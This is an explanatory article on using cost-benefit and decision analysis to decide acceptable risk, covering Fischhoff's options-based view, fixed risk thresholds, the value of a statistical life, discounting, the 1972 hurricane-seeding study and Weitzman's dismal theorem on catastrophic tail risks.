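# Cost-benefit and decision analysis as a way of deciding what risk is acceptable

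## What does it mean to decide an acceptable risk by comparing options?

Cost-benefit analysis and decision analysis are two methods for choosing between courses of action when the consequences are uncertain and some of them are harmful. In engineering and regulation, both can be used to decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts compare the available options, counting everything that matters about each, and call a risk acceptable when it comes with the best option. Many regulators instead set a numerical limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death, and permit any risk below it.

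The classic statement of this view is *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. Each option carries risks along with its benefits and costs, and an acceptable risk is the one that comes with the most acceptable option. It may not be the smallest risk available, and if all the options are poor, it may be one that nobody likes.

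The level of road risk a driver accepts can change with the options available. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, observed that a person who knowingly takes the risk of a car journey may take a bigger one to overtake a slow car, because overtaking has its own reward. The same person may put off the drive home until well after the bars have closed, because waiting is only a small inconvenience.

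Fischhoff and the other authors of the 1980 study break a decision about acceptable risk into five steps:

1. Specify the objectives, meaning what would make one outcome better than another.
2. Define the options, which may include doing nothing.
3. Identify the possible consequences of each option, harmful or not, and how likely each one is.
4. Specify how desirable the various consequences are.
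5. Analyse the options and select the best.

The steps depend on one another. Someone who studies a design's consequences in step three may think of a better design and have to return to step two. Two of the five authors, Derby and Keeney (1981), soon restated the view more briefly in *Risk Analysis*, where they wrote that any solution requires information about the alternatives, objectives, uncertainty and values.

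### The basic concepts

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. A flood with a probability of 0.01 in any year happens about once a century on average. Where there are few records, the number may be someone's considered judgement, and two careful people can judge differently. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, pointed out that such a judgement can satisfy every rule of decision theory and still be inaccurate. A choice based on an inaccurate judgement of this kind is defensible but worse than it could have been.

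The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-100 chance of losing a $300,000 house, with nothing lost otherwise, has an expected value of minus $3,000.

Expected utility is the same sum calculated with utilities, which are numbers that express how much someone prefers one outcome to another. Utilities can reflect a dislike of large losses. Suppose the owner of that house rates losing it at minus 100 and paying a $4,000 insurance premium at minus 0.8. Going uninsured has an expected utility of minus 1, so the owner should insure, even though the premium is larger than the expected loss.

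In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst adds up each option's gains and losses to everyone counted, in money, and prefers the option with the largest net gain. A $3 million flood wall that prevents $5 million of expected damage has a net gain of $2 million, so it ranks above a $1 million wall that prevents $2.5 million, which has a net gain of $1.5 million. Because everything must be in money, the analyst has to put a price on deaths avoided and discount effects that occur years later.

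Decision analysis compares options by stating the decision maker's own probabilities and values and calculating which option has the highest expected utility. A harbour master might rate a normal day's trade at 100, a day's closure at 85 and a storm while the harbour is open at 0. If the chance of a storm is 10 percent, staying open has an expected utility of 90, which is better than the 85 for closing. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected utility of staying open falls to 80, so the harbour should close.

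### Three options on a diagram

Fischhoff and colleagues plot options K, L and M on a diagram of cost against risk to show how the acceptable level of risk depends on the choice at hand. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the options are designs for a chemical plant that would all produce the same goods and differ only in cost and expected deaths over the plant's life. The last two columns add each design's cost to the monetary value of its expected deaths, using two different values per death.

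| Design | Cost | Expected deaths | Total at $4 million per death | Total at $8 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | $20 million | 10 | $60 million | $100 million |
| L | $60 million | 2 | $68 million | $76 million |
| M | $30 million | 3 | $42 million | $54 million |

Suppose at first that K and L are the only options. L costs $40 million more than K and avoids eight expected deaths, or $5 million per death avoided. A decision maker who would pay up to $8 million to avoid a death chooses L, so that person's acceptable risk is two expected deaths. Someone who would pay no more than $4 million chooses K and accepts ten expected deaths. The two agree on every fact about the plant and choose differently only because their values differ.

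Then an engineer invents M. Both people now prefer it, so the acceptable risk becomes three expected deaths for both. The invention has lowered the acceptable risk for one and raised it for the other, although neither person's values have changed. New information can reverse this. If tests show that M would cause nine deaths instead of three, its totals rise to $66 million and $102 million, and the two people go back to K and L.

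### What is wrong with a fixed number

Fischhoff and colleagues conclude from this that no all-purpose number can express acceptable risk for a society, because the choice depends on the alternatives, values and beliefs involved. They apply the point to two popular formulas, a fixed maximum probability of harm and a fixed price for each life saved.

A fixed maximum is hard to set for the chemical plant. A ceiling of twelve expected deaths would let the owner build K, although M would avoid seven more deaths for another $10 million. A ceiling of two and a half would force the owner to build L, which costs $30 million more than M and avoids only one more expected death. A ceiling of one would forbid every design. A ceiling of three works well for both of the people above, because an owner who wants to save money will then build M, but nobody could have picked three without first comparing the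 designs.

A fixed maximum also treats people in different situations alike. Fischhoff contrasts two neighbours of a factory who face the same chance of death from its emissions. One is a middle-aged employee who chose to live by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. Under a limit on individual risk, either both risks are acceptable or neither is, because the limit does not take into account how each person benefits.

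After a court case over vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency believed it had to determine an acceptable risk for each type of pollution source. Fischhoff recounts that the agency surveyed the risks Americans face and existing standards, and found no fixed level that would be acceptable in all cases. Cole and Withey had reached a similar view from research on how people perceive risk. They doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold, because societies usually decide about activities, which combine risks, benefits and less tangible factors, rather than about risk alone.

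A fixed price per life saved is closer to a comparison of options, since it weighs costs against deaths. It works well for the chemical plant because the three designs differ only in cost and deaths. Real options also differ in injuries, pollution, who is exposed and whether those people had a say. In experiments that Cole and Withey review, members of the public judged technologies by 18 characteristics, including whether the risk was involuntary, whether it could be catastrophic and whether it threatened future generations. Dread explained a good deal of how risky a technology seemed to them. These experiments cannot prove that people are right to judge risks this way. But anyone who sets one price for all deaths has decided that none of these differences should count, which is itself a value judgement.

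*Thoughts on the Establishment of Standards* (Keeney, 1974) examines when a fixed price on radiation would lead to the best choice of nuclear plant. In its example, plants could emit less radiation if consumers paid more for electricity, and the government sets an official rate of exchange between the two. The rate leads to the best plant only if it matches the rate at which society would trade radiation for cost at the best combination that engineering allows. To set it, officials need a fair idea of what the public prefers and a good understanding of the technical possibilities near that combination, so a fixed price cannot replace a comparison of options.

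### The case for thresholds

Regulators in many industries use fixed limits all the same. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and the risk is "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. (Some developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, had also set limits by 2024, but Koessler and colleagues note that these applied to what a model can do and not to how much risk it poses.)

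Predictability is a large part of a fixed limit's appeal. A known limit gives designers a clear target, as Fischhoff grants, and lets a regulator's technical staff check compliance without reopening political and ethical questions in every case. It also gives the public a simple way to see how well officials are protecting them. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that has already built something has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder to argue. The limit also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so the estimate is less likely to be ignored. They concede that this puts pressure on the estimate, because a company that cannot dispute the limit can still try to produce a low enough figure.

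Keeney's 1974 paper explains when these advantages outweigh the drawbacks. A standard only removes options. If the people deciding shared the public's values and knew all the options, a standard could never improve their choice and might remove the best one. Standards are useful because the people deciding usually want something different from what the public wants. Without a standard, the operator in Keeney's example builds a plant that is cheap and emits too much. A group of environmentalists with the same power would build one so clean that electricity becomes very expensive, which is also worse for the public than the best available plant. If the government sets the emission limit at the level of that best plant, the operator will emit as much as the limit allows. Keeney assumes full compliance and sets aside the considerable problem of finding out the public's utilities.

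On this account, a government can choose a threshold as it would choose any other option. It lists the possible thresholds, along with the option of setting no limit and deciding case by case, predicts what the regulated firms would do under each, and picks the one with the best results. In *Setting Standards* (1984), Fischhoff gave three conditions for a standard to be worth having: a general rule must be preferable to case-by-case decisions, the rule must rest on a defensible way of balancing risk against other things, and its drafters must translate that balance faithfully into operational terms. Fischhoff added that, in practice, standards often fail to do what they were meant to do.

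The Netherlands has compared options to set the legal protection standards for its dikes. In 2008, a government committee recommended making the standards at least ten times stricter everywhere, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, used cost-benefit analysis to compare the alternatives and found a case for stricter standards in only three critical regions. The state secretary for Infrastructure and the Environment accepted their results in 2012 as a basis for legislation. The researchers estimate that this change saved about 7.8 billion euros compared with the committee's plan. Once such a standard is law, dike engineers can apply it without repeating the comparison.

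Some regulators use fixed limits to decide the extreme cases and weigh options for the risks in between. In the British nuclear system, an operator whose risk lies between the two limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

### Other methods, and the place of values

Fischhoff and colleagues class cost-benefit analysis and decision analysis together as formal analysis, and compare it with two alternatives. In professional judgement, technical experts devise a solution from their own knowledge and experience. In what they call bootstrapping, policymakers look to historical precedent, assuming that the risks a society has lived with are a guide to those it should accept in future.

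They rated all three approaches on seven qualities, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and found that none of the approaches reliably identifies the best option. Each covers some features of the problem and leaves out others, so it tends to favor certain interests and recommendations. They therefore regard the choice of method as a political decision, and call the search for an "objective method" "doomed to failure".

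This applies to formal analysis as much as to its rivals, despite its explicit numbers. Setting a price on a death or a utility on an outcome plainly involves values, but Fischhoff and colleagues also find them in less obvious places. Trying to separate questions of fact from questions of value makes debates much clearer, but the separation is often incomplete because what people care about shapes which facts they look for. People may have no settled preferences about unfamiliar hazards, so their answers can shift with the wording of the question. Experts can have blind spots that outsiders do not share.

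They believe that an earlier step, defining the problem, controls many of these decisions. This step determines which options and consequences are on the list and what the key terms mean. In the chemical plant example, an analyst who left M off the list could have done every later calculation correctly and still recommended the wrong plant to both decision makers.

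## How is a cost-benefit or decision analysis carried out?

A cost-benefit analysis starts from the baseline, a forecast of what will happen without the proposed measure. Suppose a highway agency is considering a barrier down the middle of a road where cars sometimes cross into oncoming traffic. Over the past decade, these crashes killed an average of 1.5 people a year. More and more cars can now steer themselves back into their lane, so the agency expects one death a year over the next 20 years even without a barrier. Its analysts should measure the barrier's benefits against that forecast. If they used the old figure, they would overstate the benefits by half.

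US agencies do much the same in a regulatory impact analysis, the official study of a proposed rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. Their instructions are in a White House document called Circular A-4. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the 2023 version told agencies to consider how conditions would change in future, and to look far enough ahead to capture every cost or benefit that could affect the decision. (In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version, which has the same basic steps.)

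Next, the analysts list the options. The highway agency could leave the road alone, string steel cable along the middle for $60 million, or build a concrete wall for $110 million. A poor list can make the rest of the work pointless. Van Horn and Wilson (1976), in *The Status of Risk-Benefit Analysis*, complained that the alternatives in environmental impact statements usually differed so little that the decision maker had no real choice.

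The analysts then predict what each option would do. They estimate that cable would prevent half of the deaths and cost $0.6 million a year to maintain, while concrete would prevent 80 percent and cost $0.36 million. For a regulation, they would also have to predict how many firms will comply. The 2023 circular encouraged agencies to explain why if they assume full compliance despite evidence against it.

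At this point the costs are in dollars and the benefits are in deaths avoided. To subtract one from the other, the analysts need to know what the reduction in risk is worth to the people who use the road.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists measure the benefit of reducing a risk by willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to get the reduction. Suppose a contaminant in the water exposes each of a town's 100,000 people to an extra 1-in-100,000 risk of death this year, and each would pay at most $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death (100,000 × 1/100,000), so the value of a statistical life in this town is $10 million. Dividing one person's $100 by the 1/100,000 risk gives the same figure.

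The $10 million figure describes only how people in the town trade money against small risks. Nobody there has agreed to die for that amount, and most people would refuse any sum. Van Horn and Wilson thought "the value of human life" was a misleading name for the figure, but they added that no real decision can avoid the cost of reducing a risk.

Most estimates come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job would together earn an extra $10 million and suffer one more death, which again gives $10 million per death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical methods to separate, imperfectly, the effect of risk on pay from the effects of education, industry, region and other factors. Workers may also misjudge the danger or have no better job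 to go to, in which case their pay is a poor measure of what safety is worth to them.

Other researchers use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a given cut in risk. This works for risks unrelated to jobs, and for children and retired people. But respondents are not spending real money, and they often give much the same answer whatever the size of the risk. If people offer $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and also $100 to remove a risk twice as large, the implied value is $10 million in the first case and $5 million in the second.

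The US Environmental Protection Agency has long relied on 26 studies (21 of wages and five surveys), whose estimates range widely, from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars. Its central figure from those studies is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts adjust for later inflation and income growth. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the Department of Transportation chose $9.1 million for 2012 and told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million.

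The transportation department still uses that method. It has raised the figure each year to account for changes in prices and real incomes, and its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure has risen by more than half since 2012 because of these adjustments, not because of new evidence about how people value risk.

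Agencies have also disagreed about whether to value everyone's life equally. In 2024 guidance, the Consumer Product Safety Commission counted the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult value, up to about $26 million. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew that guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages.

### Discounting and net benefit

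The highway agency would pay for its barrier now and avoid deaths over the next 20 years. To compare effects at different dates, analysts convert each one into a present value, using a discount rate:

Present value = future amount ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years away. At 2 percent, $1 billion a century from now has a present value of about $138 million, because $138 million invested at 2 percent would grow to $1 billion in that time. At 7 percent, the present value is only about $1.2 million. A measure that costs $50 million today and prevents $1 billion of damage in a hundred years is therefore well worth its cost at 2 percent, but worth only a small fraction of it at 7 percent.

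Under the 2003 circular, analysts are to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate is roughly the rate at which people trade present for future consumption, and the higher is roughly the return on private investment that a regulation might displace. The 2023 version had used 2 percent. Economists give these reasons for discounting money, but whether they also justify discounting deaths is partly a moral question.

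To get the net present value of an option, the analysts subtract each year's costs from its benefits, discount the result and add up the years:

Net present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

If each death avoided on the road is valued at $14.2 million, cable is worth $7.1 million a year, or $6.5 million after upkeep, and concrete is worth $11 million a year after upkeep. Over 20 years, the results are as follows.

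| | Leave the road alone | Cable | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths remaining per year | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Net present value at 3% | $0 | $36.7 million | $53.7 million |
| Net present value at 7% | $0 | $8.9 million | $6.5 million |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the agency should build the concrete wall, so the acceptable risk is 0.2 deaths a year. At 7 percent, it should choose cable and accept 0.5 deaths a year, because concrete's extra cost comes at once, while most of the extra deaths it prevents are years away. If the analysts instead valued each death avoided at $8 million, neither barrier would be worth its cost even at 3 percent, and the agency should accept one death a year. These inputs are all within the range that US agencies have used or studied.

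This is why analysts do a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see whether the recommendation changes. Van Horn and Wilson advised repeating the calculation with several discount rates. But they objected to adjusting the rate to allow for uncertainty or for damage that gets worse with time. If a chemical will become more expensive to clean up as it builds up, the analyst should enter the higher costs in the years when they occur, where others can see and question them.

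Some effects have no convincing price. A concrete wall, for example, might make the road uglier and keep deer from crossing. Analysts can describe such effects in a table beside the net benefit, and the 2023 circular recommended that agencies display this table prominently. The agency has to judge whether the unpriced effects are large enough to reverse the result. For the choice between cable and concrete at 3 percent, they would have to be worth about $17 million.

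### How decision analysis works

A decision analyst often begins by drawing a decision tree. Squares stand for choices and circles for events outside the decision maker's control, with a branch for each possibility. At the end of every path, the analyst writes down how good or bad the outcome is. The analyst then works backwards from the outcomes, averaging the branches at each circle, weighted by their probabilities, and keeping the best branch at each square. By the start of the tree, the analyst has found the best choice now and the best response to whatever may happen later.

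The probabilities often have to come from experts. An analyst can elicit one by offering a choice between two imaginary bets. For example, a meteorologist could choose between winning a prize if a storm reaches the harbour tomorrow and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. The analyst changes the number of red balls until the meteorologist has no preference. If that happens at 20, the meteorologist's probability of a storm is 0.2.

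A long record can mislead if conditions have changed. In *Reflections on Planning and Analysis for Extreme Events*, North (2002) criticised analysts who give the highest river level in 100 years of data a probability of 1 in 100. People may have cleared the forests or changed the channels upstream since then, so the same rain may now produce a different flood. For rare events, North recommends breaking the path to disaster into steps and judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. North and colleagues used this method for NASA in the 1970s to estimate the chance that a Viking spacecraft would contaminate Mars. They considered the landing, the release of microbes, the microbes' transport across the planet and whether the microbes could reproduce where they ended up. The team had data for some steps but had to rely on judgement for others.

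The analyst next assigns values to the outcomes, and can use more imaginary bets to measure the decision maker's attitude to risk. Suppose the owner of a small company would be equally happy with $6.3 million for certain or an even chance of $2 million or $20 million. If $2 million has a utility of 0 and $20 million a utility of 1, then $6.3 million must have a utility of 0.5. The gamble is worth $11 million on average, so this owner would give up $4.7 million of that average to avoid the risk. After a few more questions, the analyst can draw a curve giving the utility of any sum in between. A large corporation's curve might be almost straight over the same range, because neither result would matter much to it.

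When a decision involves several objectives, as many do, the usual method is to score each option from 0 to 1 on every objective, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. For example, a water company choosing between two reservoir sites might give cost a weight of 0.5, households displaced 0.3 and wetland lost 0.2. A site would score 0 on cost at $150 million and 1 at $50 million. The scale for households displaced would run from 400 (0) to none (1), and the scale for wetland lost from 200 hectares (0) to none (1).

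| Site | Cost | Households displaced | Wetland lost | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper valley | $60 million (0.9) | 300 (0.25) | 50 hectares (0.75) | 0.675 |
| Lower valley | $110 million (0.4) | 40 (0.9) | 100 hectares (0.5) | 0.57 |

The company should choose the upper valley, but if it moved 0.15 of the weight from cost to displaced households, the lower valley would score higher, 0.645 to 0.578. The weights have to match the scales. A weight of 0.5 on cost means that saving the full $100 million matters as much as going from worst to best on both other objectives together. If the most expensive site cost only $70 million, the same weight would make small savings far too important. Simple addition also works only if the value of one objective does not depend on how well the option does on another. Otherwise, the analyst needs a more complicated formula.

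Decision analysis can also show whether to learn more before choosing. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be if something is learned first. When the harbour master from the previous section faces a 20 percent chance of a storm, the best choice is to close, for a utility of 85. With a perfect forecast, the harbour master would stay open on the 80 percent of days without a storm, each rated at 100, and close on the rest, each rated at 85. The average would be 97, so the forecast is worth 12 points of utility.

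A real forecast is sometimes wrong, so it is worth less than a perfect one. A forecast is worth nothing if no result it could give would change the decision. North observed that textbooks used in most American business and engineering schools explain the method, yet people rarely use it, especially for decisions about public safety.

### The decision to seed hurricanes

In a 1972 *Science* paper, *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*, Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North applied all of this to the question of whether the US government should seed a hurricane that was about to hit the coast. Since 1962, researchers on a government programme called Project Stormfury had been seeding hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them from aircraft. They hoped to make clouds grow outside the eyewall, the ring of fastest winds around the centre, so that a wider and weaker ring would replace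 it. Project rules barred these experiments on storms about to reach inhabited land.

The government already had some interest in the method. *Physical View of Cloud Seeding* (1970), by the Commerce Department official Myron Tribus, had urged using decision analysis for cloud seeding, and the department paid for the hurricane study at the Stanford Research Institute.

The main evidence came from Hurricane Debbie in August 1969. Aircraft seeded it on two days, and its peak winds fell by about 30 percent on one and 15 percent on the other. But hurricanes strengthen and weaken by themselves. Howard and colleagues considered three theories about the average effect of seeding on peak winds: a 15 percent reduction, no effect, and a 10 percent increase. They judged that the probabilities of these theories before Debbie were 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10. Winds were roughly five times as likely to fall as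 much as Debbie's did if seeding reduced them as if it had no effect. Updating the probabilities on this evidence gave 0.49 for a reduction, 0.49 for no effect and 0.02 for an increase.

They then imagined a hurricane 12 hours from land that would cause $100 million of property damage if its winds stayed the same. They estimated that damage rises with wind speed to the power 4.36, so a 16 percent increase in wind speed nearly doubles the damage. They divided the possible changes in wind speed into five ranges and used one typical value for each.

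| Change in peak wind | Property damage | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | $335.8 million | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| +16% | $191.1 million | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| None | $100 million | 0.392 | 0.480 |
| −16% | $46.7 million | 0.255 | 0.206 |
| −34% | $16.3 million | 0.172 | 0.054 |

The expected loss is $116 million without seeding and about $94.3 million with it, including $0.25 million for the operation. Seeding also makes damage above any given level less likely, so a government that cared only about property damage should seed whether or not it was averse to risk.

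The table also shows a serious political problem, which is that a seeded hurricane has an 18 percent chance of growing stronger before it reaches land. Most of those storms would have strengthened anyway, but nobody could prove it to people who had lost their houses. They would blame the government and might sue. Howard and colleagues therefore added a "responsibility cost", the extra damage that the government would accept to avoid being held responsible. They set it at 50 percent of the property damage if winds rose by 32 percent, 30 percent if they rose by 16 percent, 5 percent if they did not change and nothing if they fell.

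This adds about $16.6 million to the expected loss from seeding and brings it to $111 million. Seeding is still better, but its advantage shrinks from nearly $22 million to about $5 million. Leaving the hurricane alone would be better if the responsibility costs were a third larger, or if the probability that seeding works were below about 0.41 and the probability that it has no effect were correspondingly higher.

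Because the two options are so close, further knowledge is valuable. If officials knew which theory was true, they would seed only if seeding reduced the wind. The expected loss would then be about $78 million in the 49 percent of cases where it does and $116 million in the rest, or $97 million on average. Perfect information is therefore worth nearly $14 million for a single hurricane.

An experiment on a storm out at sea could not provide perfect information, because natural changes can hide or imitate the effect of seeding. A rough calculation with the same model suggests that one test would still be worth about $3 million for the next hurricane alone. Officials would seed that hurricane only if the winds in the test fell by more than 10 percent. Since the results would also help with later storms, Howard and colleagues concluded that experiments were worth far more than they would cost.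 They recommended that the government allow seeding in an emergency and encourage it as research.

### What critics said, and what happened

In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, Mosteller wrote in 1979 that the article and the letters it provoked were still far from a substantial cost-benefit analysis. Mosteller wanted to know about losses in one region that offset gains in another, the costs of lawsuits, including international ones, and how much the technique was likely to improve with further research. To show how far the effects could spread, Mosteller described a case in which hail is suppressed so that farmers can grow more grain on poor land, and the government might then pay them not to grow it.

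Mosteller was asking how to divide research funds across all of weather modification, while the 1972 paper compared two ways of dealing with one storm, so part of this criticism concerns a different question. The point about other regions does apply, because a seeded hurricane that changed course might spare one city and hit another. The geneticist Lederberg (1971), in *Stormfury Project*, saw no evidence that anyone could steer a hurricane. That makes such an outcome less likely but does not settle how people in the second city would react. At about the same time, the magazine *Resources* raised other doubts, including the loss of rain that hurricanes bring and possible ecological effects. The calculation in the table leaves both out.

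The probabilities were open to challenge too. They relied heavily on the judgement of people working on Project Stormfury, without an independent statistical analysis of all the experimental data. The shift from 0.15 to 0.49 depended on just two days of seeding and an estimate of how much hurricanes vary naturally.

That estimate proved very important. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, records that the project seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and that winds fell by 10 to 30 percent on four of those days. Later observations showed that unseeded hurricanes often replace their eyewalls and weaken in the same way, and that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water (liquid water below its freezing point) for silver iodide to have much effect. The government ended the project in 1983.

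Seeding therefore probably does nothing, which Howard and colleagues had thought about as likely as not. If officials had followed their advice, property damage would have been about the same, and the government would sometimes have been blamed for a natural disaster. By the paper's figures, seeding that has no effect is about $23 million worse than leaving the storm alone, almost entirely because of responsibility costs. This does not make the recommendation unreasonable in 1972, since no one then knew which theory was true, but it strengthens the paper's case for experiments and for watching unseeded storms.

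In a later study, *Does It Make Sense to Modify Tropical Cyclones*, Klima, Morgan and colleagues (2011) compared weakening a hurricane with strengthening the buildings in its path. They simulated 27 versions of a storm resembling Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, by combining three possible wind speeds, three headings and three speeds of travel. To weaken the storm, they imagined floating pumps that would bring cold water to the surface, at a cost of $400 million to $700 million per storm. If the pumps worked, they could reduce net losses from a very intense hurricane more than stronger buildings would. For average storms, shutters and stronger roofs were more economical, and they would work even if the forecast was wrong. Howard and colleagues had not considered stronger buildings, although with only 12 hours left there would have been no time to build them.

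### How the two methods differ

Cost-benefit analysts try to use the values of everyone affected, as shown by what they would pay. Rich people can pay more, so their wishes count for more unless the analyst applies distributional weights, which make a dollar count differently depending on who receives it. Decision analysts use the values of whoever has to decide. This is straightforward when the owner of a company decides, but in government it may be unclear who the decision maker is, and an official may prefer to pass the decision to someone else.

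The responsibility cost shows how much this can matter. It belongs in a decision analysis for the government, because officials care about blame and lawsuits. Most of it would disappear in a cost-benefit analysis for the whole country, because blame is mainly a problem for the officials, and compensation is a loss to taxpayers but an equal gain to recipients. Including the responsibility cost reduces the advantage of seeding from nearly $22 million to $5 million, and a slightly more cautious government would choose not to seed.

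The other difference is in the units. A cost-benefit analyst must leave anything without a price out of the total, whereas a decision analyst can combine deaths, wetlands and dollars directly through utilities and weights. The decision analyst doesn't have to ask what people would pay for a wetland, but the weights still set a trade-off between money and other effects. The water company's weights imply that it would spend up to $150,000 to avoid displacing one household, whether or not anyone at the company has calculated that figure. Van Horn and Wilson describe an approach in which the analyst lists lives lost, property damage and other effects in their own units, without adding them up, and leaves the trade-offs to the decision maker. The decision maker must then weigh the effects without a formula, and other people may find it hard to tell what weights were used.

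## Does the method work for very unlikely catastrophes?

An asteroid two kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once in 250,000 years and might kill 1.5 billion people. Nobody has ever seen such an impact, but analysts can still estimate how much preventing one would be worth. The American judge Richard Posner did this in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *The Big One*, a review of the book by Parson (2007), Posner valued each life at $2 million, which puts the total loss at $3 quadrillion. Multiplying that by the yearly probability gives an expected loss of $12 billion a year. At the time, people were spending about $4 million a year on the problem. A programme that removed just 1 percent of the risk would be worth up to $120 million a year, so Posner had good reason to recommend spending more.

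Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters, so estimates of the probability of an impact are fairly reliable. Analysts have much less evidence for most other catastrophes. The answer may then depend on how they treat the very worst cases, on whether their reasoning contains a mistake, or on a monetary value for human extinction that isn't based on any actual payment.

### When the worst cases dominate the result

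Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the worst cases can overwhelm everything else in a calculation of expected utility. The argument begins with a utility function that economists often use:

U(C) = C^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η)

Here C is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and η measures aversion to risk. An extra dollar is worth C^(−η), which economists call marginal utility. If η is 2, the dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 100 times as much to people who have lost 90 percent.

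Weitzman asked how much consumption people should give up today to be sure of one extra unit in the distant future. The answer is the expected value of that unit, multiplied by a factor β that discounts future utility:

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a known mean μ and standard deviation s. The answer is then finite:

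E[M] = β × exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

But nobody knows s, which controls how widely outcomes can vary. Analysts have to estimate it from a limited record, and a run of mild outcomes is possible even if s is large. When they average over the possible values of s, under standard assumptions about what they knew beforehand, the bell curve becomes a distribution with fatter tails. The probability of extreme losses then falls too slowly, as the losses grow, to offset the rapid rise in the value of an extra unit of consumption, so E[M] is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but E[M] remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

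Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". In its formal version, consumption has a floor, and E[M] grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. Taken literally, it means society should give up almost everything it has to protect the future from climate change.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) shows how this happens using two simple distributions. Both give about a 10 percent chance that the world will warm by at least 4.5°C by the end of the century. The chance of 20°C or more is about 1 in 22,000 under the thin-tailed distribution and about 1 in 60 under the fat-tailed one. Pindyck assumed that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level, a much larger loss than in most economic models of climate damage. With η at 2 and a thin tail, an extra dollar in the future is worth on average 13 times as much as it would be without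 warming. With a fat tail, its expected value is infinite.

Pindyck objected that marginal utility should not rise to infinity. Losing all consumption usually means death, and people pay large but finite sums to avoid death. The expected value therefore becomes finite if an extra dollar stops gaining value beyond some level of warming. Pindyck's equations give these results for different limits:

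| Warming at which the value of a dollar stops rising | Consumption left | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 14% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | – | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives a stronger case for action than the fat-tailed one because it makes moderately severe warming more likely, so fat tails alone do not justify unlimited spending.

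Weitzman had expected this reply. A cap removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the cap, and nobody knows where it belongs. In the table, moving the limit from 6°C to 20°C more than doubles the fat-tailed result but raises the thin-tailed one by only about a sixth. Weitzman derived a cap from the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times more per person, the floor falls to 0.1 percent. Weitzman thought the only real way to avoid the problem was to have solid prior knowledge that total damage has a limit, as it does for a factory fire but may not for climate change.

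Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, set out the special assumptions needed for the expected value of an extra dollar to be infinite. Suppose that, when consumption is very low, the probability density of a level c is proportional to c^k. The expected value is then finite only if k + 1 is greater than η. With η at 2, it is finite if k is 1.5 and infinite if k is 0.5. An infinite value therefore requires a very fat tail or people who are very averse to risk. Nordhaus also examined two collections of historical data on collapses in consumption and found that their tails were not fat enough. These data are useful evidence about wars and depressions, but they cannot include a collapse that nobody survived.

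The same utility function also has absurd consequences. Suppose an asteroid might reduce the world's consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Nordhaus pointed out that, under this function, the world should spend the money however small the probability was, even if it was 1 divided by a number with a million digits.

Finally, Nordhaus noted that the theorem contains no policies. A catastrophe matters to a decision only if one of the options would make it less likely or less severe. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the choice between two telescopes, even though they might account for most of the expected loss.

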